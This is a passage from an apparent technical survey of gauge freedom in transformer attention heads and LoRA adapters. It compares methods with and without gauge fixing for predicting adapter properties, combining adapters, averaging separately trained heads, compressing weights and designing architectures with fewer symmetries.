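In the example above, a query containing only a₁ and a key containing only b₁ have a score of 1. Splitting the QK product into a₁b₁ᵀ and a₂b₂ᵀ assigns the entire score to the first piece, so removing the second doesn't change the score. The SVD assigns 0.8 to its first term and 0.2 to its second, so removing either one does. Both splits add up to the same product, but if inputs usually contain one pair at a time, a criterion based on function favours the split into a₁b₁ᵀ and a₂b₂ᵀ.

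Such a criterion also avoids the ambiguity of the factors. If a piece has the form uvᵀ, doubling u and halving v gives the same piece. A change of basis inside a head multiplies W_Q and each of its pieces on the left by Gᵀ, and the keys change to compensate. Removing a piece from one version and the corresponding piece from the other then leaves the same attention scores. A criterion that depends only on the network's outputs therefore selects corresponding pieces in equivalent networks.

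The disadvantage is that this requires data and training, whereas an SVD needs only the weights. Gentile and colleagues make this contrast with earlier forms of parameter decomposition. The pieces also depend on the inputs in the training data, because there is no reason to separate two features that always occur together.

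## Comparisons of methods with and without gauge fixing

Removing gauge freedom takes extra work, and we cannot determine by algebra whether that work is worthwhile. The most direct test is to do the same task twice, once with the original trained weights and once with the gauge freedom removed. LoRA adapters suit these tests because developers train thousands of them for the same base model.

### Predicting what an adapter does

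Someone who downloads an adapter may not know what data its developer used or how well it performs. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim et al., 2024) trained neural networks to infer such properties from the weights alone. The study used 3,900 adapters that each teach an image generator to draw one celebrity, 2,046 adapters for subsets of ten image classes, and 2,000 language model adapters trained on different sets of science questions. Every adapter started from its own random values.

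They compared five kinds of input to the predicting network:

- the raw entries of B and A,
- B and A after the rotation that brings them closest to a template adapter,
- the singular values of BA,
- all entries of BA, and
- a reduced product Φ(BA)Ψ, where the network learns Φ and Ψ.

The last method, GL-net, computes the reduced product as (ΦB)(AΨ), so it never has to form BA. The result is a matrix of about 32 × 32 entries in which any G cancels. On new adapters, the five inputs gave these results:

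| Input | Image quality, error | Celebrity attributes, accuracy | Image classes, accuracy | Number of classes, accuracy | Exam score, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 0.988 | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 0.107 |
| Rotated factors | 0.175 | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% | 0.965 |
| Singular values | 0.148 | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 0.983 |
| Full product | 0.169 | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 0.981 |
| Reduced product | 0.111 | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 0.987 |

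Image quality means how well the generated images match their prompts. An error of 1 corresponds to always guessing the average, and R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

With raw factors, the network had an error of 0.047 on the adapters it trained on but 0.988 on new ones, so it memorized examples without learning a rule. Rotation of the factors alone fixed most of this, although it accounts for only 6 of the 16 dimensions of gauge freedom at rank 4.

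No invariant input was best for everything. Singular values, which give the strength of an update but not its directions, were the best predictor of how many classes an adapter had learned but a poor predictor of which ones. GL-net seems to have counted classes by recognizing each one. If it was right about each of the ten classes 90.4% of the time, and its errors added a class as often as they dropped one, about 46% of its totals would be right, close to the 46.8% measured.

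The full product was competitive in accuracy but ran out of memory for the largest models. GL-net took at most a few seconds per adapter at every size tested.

### Canonical factors as input

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison using a canonical form. Their predictor, W2T, computes the SVD of each update from its factors and passes each singular component to a transformer as a separate token. They compared it with GL-net and with three networks of different designs that read raw factors.

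Their collections contain 10,177 adapters for celebrities, 11,788 for single photographs of birds, 20,000 for single sentences with emotion labels (GoEmotions), and 10,000 for science questions. The first three tasks are to predict attributes of the training data. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each attribute and then averages across attributes, so rare attributes count as much as common ones. The last task is to predict test accuracy, and the table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual values.

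| Predictor | Celebrities, macro-F1 | Birds, macro-F1 | Emotions, macro-F1 | Test accuracy, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors, MLP | 7.73 | 7.44 | 2.87 | 0.716 |
| Raw factors, CNN | 15.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.754 |
| Raw factors, ViT | 6.07 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 0.713 |
| GL-net | 48.61 | 10.73 | 1.17 | 0.942 |
| W2T | 50.38 | 18.34 | 5.67 | 0.954 |

For celebrities, the large improvement comes from handling the gauge freedom. The choice between building the symmetry into the predictor, as GL-net does, and fixing the gauge first, as W2T does, matters much less. Model size does not explain the improvement, because the raw-factor networks were larger, with 40 to 78 million parameters compared with 23 million for GL-net and 18 million for W2T. The advantage also held for adapters for a slightly newer version of the image generator, where W2T scored 48.06, GL-net 46.41 and the best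 raw-factor network 11.51.

The emotion results, measured by AUROC, are poor for every method. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. W2T reached 61.25% and GL-net 47.77%. GL-net is exactly invariant, so invariance alone does not ensure good predictions. Each of these adapters came from one to four passes over a single sentence, which probably left little trace in the weights.

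Raw factors were more useful for predicting test accuracy. This makes sense if accuracy depends partly on how far training moved the weights, because rotating the inner coordinates changes the entries of B and A but not their norms.

Han and colleagues also used the networks trained on test accuracy to search a pool of 1,296 adapters for those that share a task with a given adapter. They measured NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant adapters appear nearer the top of the first ten results. W2T scored 65.7%, GL-net 44.0%, and the raw-factor networks at most 27.8%. Comparing raw weights by cosine similarity gave 35.7%. A random order would score about 25%, since each of the four tasks accounts for about a quarter of the pool. W2T did no better than this on adapters trained on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, where it scored 25%.

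### How much of the gain comes from the gauge

W2T differs from the raw-factor networks in more than its input, so Han and colleagues also tested W2T without the canonical form, replacing the singular components with one long list of the entries of B and A. The celebrity scores fell almost to the level of the raw-factor networks, while removing other parts of W2T lowered them much less.

This is good evidence for the canonical form, but the replacement also removed the division into components and the explicit singular values. A stricter control would combine each column of B with the matching row of A into one token, which would keep the division into r components while leaving the gauge free.

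In a second test, they applied 30 random changes of basis to each adapter at each of several increasing strengths. W2T's internal representation and predictions hardly changed, as the algebra implies. Without the canonical form, both changed considerably. This latter result is more informative because it shows that training on thousands of raw adapters did not teach the network to ignore the choice of basis.

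A short calculation shows why this is hard to learn. Suppose each adapter in a collection has factors BQ and QᵀA, where Q is a random rotation or reflection. Since −Q is as likely as Q, the average of BQ is zero whatever B is. Any fixed weighted sum of the entries of BQ therefore averages to zero for every adapter, and so does any weighted sum of the entries of QᵀA. The information survives only in combinations such as

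(BQ)(QᵀA) = BA and (BQ)(BQ)ᵀ = BBᵀ.

A network that reads raw entries has to discover these products from its training examples. GL-net and W2T have them from the start.

As with attention heads, plain gradient descent from a random Gaussian initialization makes all rotated versions of an adapter equally likely, but Adam does not. The calculation therefore describes real collections of adapters only approximately.

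### Combining adapters

Gauge fixing has a smaller effect when a method continues to train after reading the factors. Li and colleagues combine adapters for different tasks by training small matrices between their factors. The matrix C_ij adds the term B_i C_ij A_j to the update, so adapter i can use the input directions of adapter j. When a new adapter i joins, the method trains only the matrices C_ij for which j is the new adapter or an earlier one.

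To test the role of the factors, they rewrote the same adapters with different but equivalent factors and repeated the procedure. The final scores varied by 2.8 points on average. When they first converted every adapter to its balanced SVD factors, the variation fell to 0.7 points.

The variation must come from training. If B_i becomes B_i G_i and A_j becomes G_j⁻¹A_j, replacing C_ij with G_i⁻¹C_ij G_j gives the same update, so every set of factors allows the same combined models. Training also starts from the same combined model for every set, because the method initially sets the new adapter's own matrix to 0.3 times the identity and its links to other adapters to zero, neither of which a change of basis affects. Training then takes different paths, as it does for equivalent checkpoints. The remaining 0.7 points probably reflect rounding and randomness in training.

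The canonical form did not raise the average score. Li and colleagues compared six versions of the method that differed in their factors and in their rules about which adapters may influence which. All six scored within 1.7 points of each other, with overlapping confidence intervals. The complete method beat the strongest of 14 alternatives by 7.3 points on average, but gauge fixing can't explain that lead. The lead more likely comes from training on data from all the tasks each time the method adds an adapter, while several of the alternatives only merge finished updates.

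Canonical factors help here by making results reproducible. An arbitrary choice of factors typically changes the result by 2.8 points, which is more than the six versions differ from each other. A researcher who tested each version with different factors could therefore misidentify the best one.

### Averaging separately trained heads

Gauge freedom has a much clearer effect on weight averaging. In the example with loss ½(xy − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their average, (0, 0), has a loss of ½. Flipping both signs of the second point before averaging makes the two points coincide, so their average also has zero loss.

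The loss barrier measures this problem for trained networks. It is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two sets of weights exceeds the corresponding average of the losses at the ends. Tran and colleagues used their 2026 theorem on attention symmetries to reduce the barrier in two steps:

1. Pair the heads of the two networks so that their QK and OV products differ as little as possible.
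2. Within each pair, change the basis of one head to bring its stored factors as close as possible to the other's. Start with the best rotation, then refine it by gradient descent over all allowed changes of basis.

With RoPE, the second step can only scale and rotate each plane of the query-key pair, which splits that part into small separate problems.

In the main ablation, they took small transformers with six layers of four heads, reset the first attention layer, and retrained only that layer from different random seeds. The table gives the remaining loss barrier as a percentage of the barrier without any alignment:

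| Data | Positions | Heads paired only | With rotation | With full alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | absolute | 78.3% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | RoPE | 79.1% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | absolute | 91.4% | 15.7% | 10.3% |
| IMDB | RoPE | 88.7% | 16.4% | 11.1% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | absolute | 61.8% | 10.9% | 7.1% |
| DBPedia | RoPE | 62.4% | 11.3% | 7.4% |

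Pairing the heads removes only part of the barrier, although the chosen pairing was close to the best of the 24 possible. Most of the improvement comes from rotating the inner coordinates, and the further refinement adds a smaller but useful gain. This is expected if training leaves the factors roughly balanced but arbitrarily rotated. Putterman and colleagues similarly found that rotating adapters towards a template recovers most of the accuracy that raw factors lose.

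The results for the two kinds of position encoding are similar, which is surprising because RoPE leaves far less query-key freedom to adjust. Two explanations are plausible. The value-output freedom is the same in both cases and may account for much of the improvement. RoPE also rotates each plane at a fixed speed, so the query and key coordinates of two separately trained heads already correspond and need less alignment. The ablation aligns the query-key and value-output pairs together, so it cannot separate these explanations.

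Retraining one layer is an easy case because the frozen layers keep the basis of the residual stream fixed. When Tran and colleagues retrained whole models, they found low barriers only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text datasets, the barriers remained despite many attempts with different head orders and seeds.

The large models may still have a low-loss connection. The procedure aligns heads and neurons but not the basis of the residual stream, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general way to check whether an alignment is the best possible.

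### Compressing one network

Equivalent weights can compress to different sizes. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* searches for the version of a trained network that an ordinary compression program shrinks to the smallest file. The search tries changes to the weights, compresses the result with that program, and keeps a change only if the file shrinks and the network passes an equivalence test.

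The paper distinguishes three levels of exactness:

- In the strict level, the outputs on sampled inputs are identical after the weights have been stored.
- In the tolerance level, they differ by less than a set numerical threshold.
- In the data-based level, the network may change noticeably on some inputs as long as its behaviour on real text stays close to the original.

For SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the strict search used changes such as reordering neurons and rescaling them by powers of two. It saved 14,416 bytes, about 0.007% of the 208.5-million-byte compressed file. The tolerance level saved about 16,200 bytes. The data-based level, which goes beyond gauge transformations, saved 43.4 million bytes, or 20.8%.

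Even the strict saving depended partly on the compressor. The search used Zstandard, and with three other compressors the savings on the same weights fell to between about 300 and 6,100 bytes. Under Zstandard, the saving was almost the same for a model more than twice as large, at 14,205 bytes.

The adapter results are similar. A public rank-8 adapter took up 4,287,504 bytes. Rebalancing the scales of its factors saved 838 bytes, and the best change of basis found saved 857, or 0.02%. Rotations alone saved 64 bytes. In a test on five checkpoints from one adapter's training run, the search could change the basis of 196 factor pairs in each of the last four checkpoints. It saved just 97 bytes out of a total of 60.57 million.

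To check that the method could find a useful change of basis if one existed, the paper scrambled the factors of an artificial adapter in a series of checkpoints. Undoing the scrambling reduced the size of the series from 6,162 bytes to 2,744, or by 55.5%. Rotations and reorderings saved nothing, because the scrambling also stretched the inner coordinates.

Counting dimensions suggests that exact gauge fixing could save only a little in a single adapter. In a rank-8 adapter on a 768 × 768 matrix, the identity-block form would fix the 64 redundant numbers in advance, so a program could leave them out and save about 0.5%. The remaining numbers would need rounding, so the result would usually not meet the strict standard. The measured saving is well below 0.5%, which may partly reflect the limits of the search.

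### Why separate training runs matter

How much gauge fixing helps depends on whether the weights being compared already share coordinates. Two adapters or heads that start from different random values end up with unrelated inner coordinates, even if they learn the same function. A predictor or an average that pairs these coordinates by index therefore combines unrelated quantities. Gauge fixing removes differences between the factors that do not affect the function and can be as large as the factors themselves.

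Within one training run, each checkpoint inherits its coordinates from the previous one. For example, *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* compares Qwen3-0.6B with a version fine-tuned on maths problems. Storing the difference between the two models' weights for eight neurons took 30,720 bytes. No alignment made the difference smaller, because fine-tuning had preserved the correspondence between neurons. Random rewrites of only one model increased it to between 61,435 and 79,864 bytes.

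A single set of weights has no second set to align with, so changing the basis only replaces one list of irregular numbers with another. Only a small share of the numbers is redundant.

Comparisons between the heads of one network are a partial exception, since each head has its own scale. Kim's pruning audits used this, but the natural differences in scale were small in the checkpoints Kim measured.

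This explanation could be tested on two collections of adapters, one with a separate random initialization for each adapter and one with a shared initialization. If the explanation is right, networks that read raw factors should do much better on the second collection, and converting the factors to a canonical form should help less.

### Networks built with less freedom

Designers can remove some gauge freedom from the architecture instead of fixing the gauge after training. In *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) do this by stacking the query matrices of all heads in a layer into one square matrix W_Q and fixing it to the identity. Each head's query is then a slice of the residual vector.

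Karbevski and Mijoski start from the freedom to change the residual basis. In a model without normalization, choosing S = W_Q turns a layer's query matrix into W_Q S⁻¹ = I. This works for one layer if W_Q is invertible, but all layers must share the same S. They prove that every layer's query matrix can be turned into the identity at once if a model without normalization either has no residual connection around its neuron layers or uses the same weights in all layers, but ordinary language models meet neither condition.

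They nevertheless trained models of GPT-2 Small's dimensions with every query matrix fixed:

| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.95 million | 2.944 |
| Standard with smaller neuron layers | 77.88 million | 2.955 |
| Fixed queries | 77.88 million | 2.944 |
| Fixed queries with larger neuron layers | 84.95 million | 2.929 |

The model with fixed queries matched the standard one with 8% fewer parameters. Gauge freedom accounts for only about 12% of the 12 × 768² = 7,077,888 parameters removed. The query-key freedom of all heads has 589,824 dimensions, and the residual basis adds 293,761. The other removed parameters could affect the function, but the experiment suggests that a model of this size can do without them.

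The models with fixed queries also used peak learning rates about three to four times as high as those of the standard models, which kept the usual GPT-2 setting. Karbevski and Mijoski argue that fixed queries make higher rates possible because the attention scores then depend on one learned matrix instead of a product of two. Some of the gain could still come from tuning the learning rate. They list runs with several random seeds as future work.

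*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) keeps all the matrices but adds random biases to the queries and values. Each batch uses newly drawn biases, which are not trained, and the finished model uses their averages. A change of basis in an attention head would have to preserve these biases, so the coordinates are no longer interchangeable during training.

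However, the finished model keeps most of its freedom. If b is the average query bias, the query W_Q x + b becomes GᵀW_Q x + b, and for full-rank keys the scores stay the same only if Gᵀb = b. In a 64-dimensional head without RoPE, this imposes 64 conditions on 4,096 numbers, leaving 4,032 dimensions. If the average value bias is zero, as in one of the paper's settings, the value-output pair keeps all 4,096 dimensions.

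*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* reports that, in models with 124 million parameters, the biases substantially improved simple optimizers, which sometimes matched more complex ones that use more memory. This result concerns training, where the changing biases matter, and does not require the final weights to be unique.

The paper also reports that heads use the preferred direction to amplify meaningful classes of tokens. The fixed bias adds bᵀW_K y to the score of every token y, so one can calculate which tokens' scores it raises most. One can do the same for ordinary heads with a learned query bias, because b_QᵀW_K does not change with the basis of the head.

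*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) introduces two ways to modify standard networks to reduce their symmetries. One fixes some of each neuron's weights at random constants during training, choosing different weights for each neuron, so swapping two neurons no longer gives a valid set of weights. Separately trained copies of the modified networks could be linearly interpolated without first matching their neurons. Bayesian training, which estimates a distribution over weights, also became faster and more effective.

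*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) explains why other modifications of this kind fail to make averaging work, even though they remove the exact symmetry. A network receives only certain inputs, and neurons that are not interchangeable in general may still be interchangeable on those. Suppose a layer has two inputs that are always equal, x₁ = x₂ = s, and one neuron can read only x₁ while another can read only x₂. Their weights are not interchangeable for general inputs, but either neuron can compute the same functions of s with a weight of the same size, so which neuron learns which function still depends on chance.

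If instead x₂ = 0.1s, both neurons can still compute the same functions, but the second needs a weight ten times as large. Weight decay then favours giving the feature with the larger weight on s to the first neuron, so separate runs are more likely to assign the features the same way. Bürgin and colleagues generalize this idea by calculating the smallest weight norm each neuron needs to compute a given function on the data. Removing a symmetry from the architecture makes neurons correspond across runs only if swapping their roles would noticeably increase the required norm.
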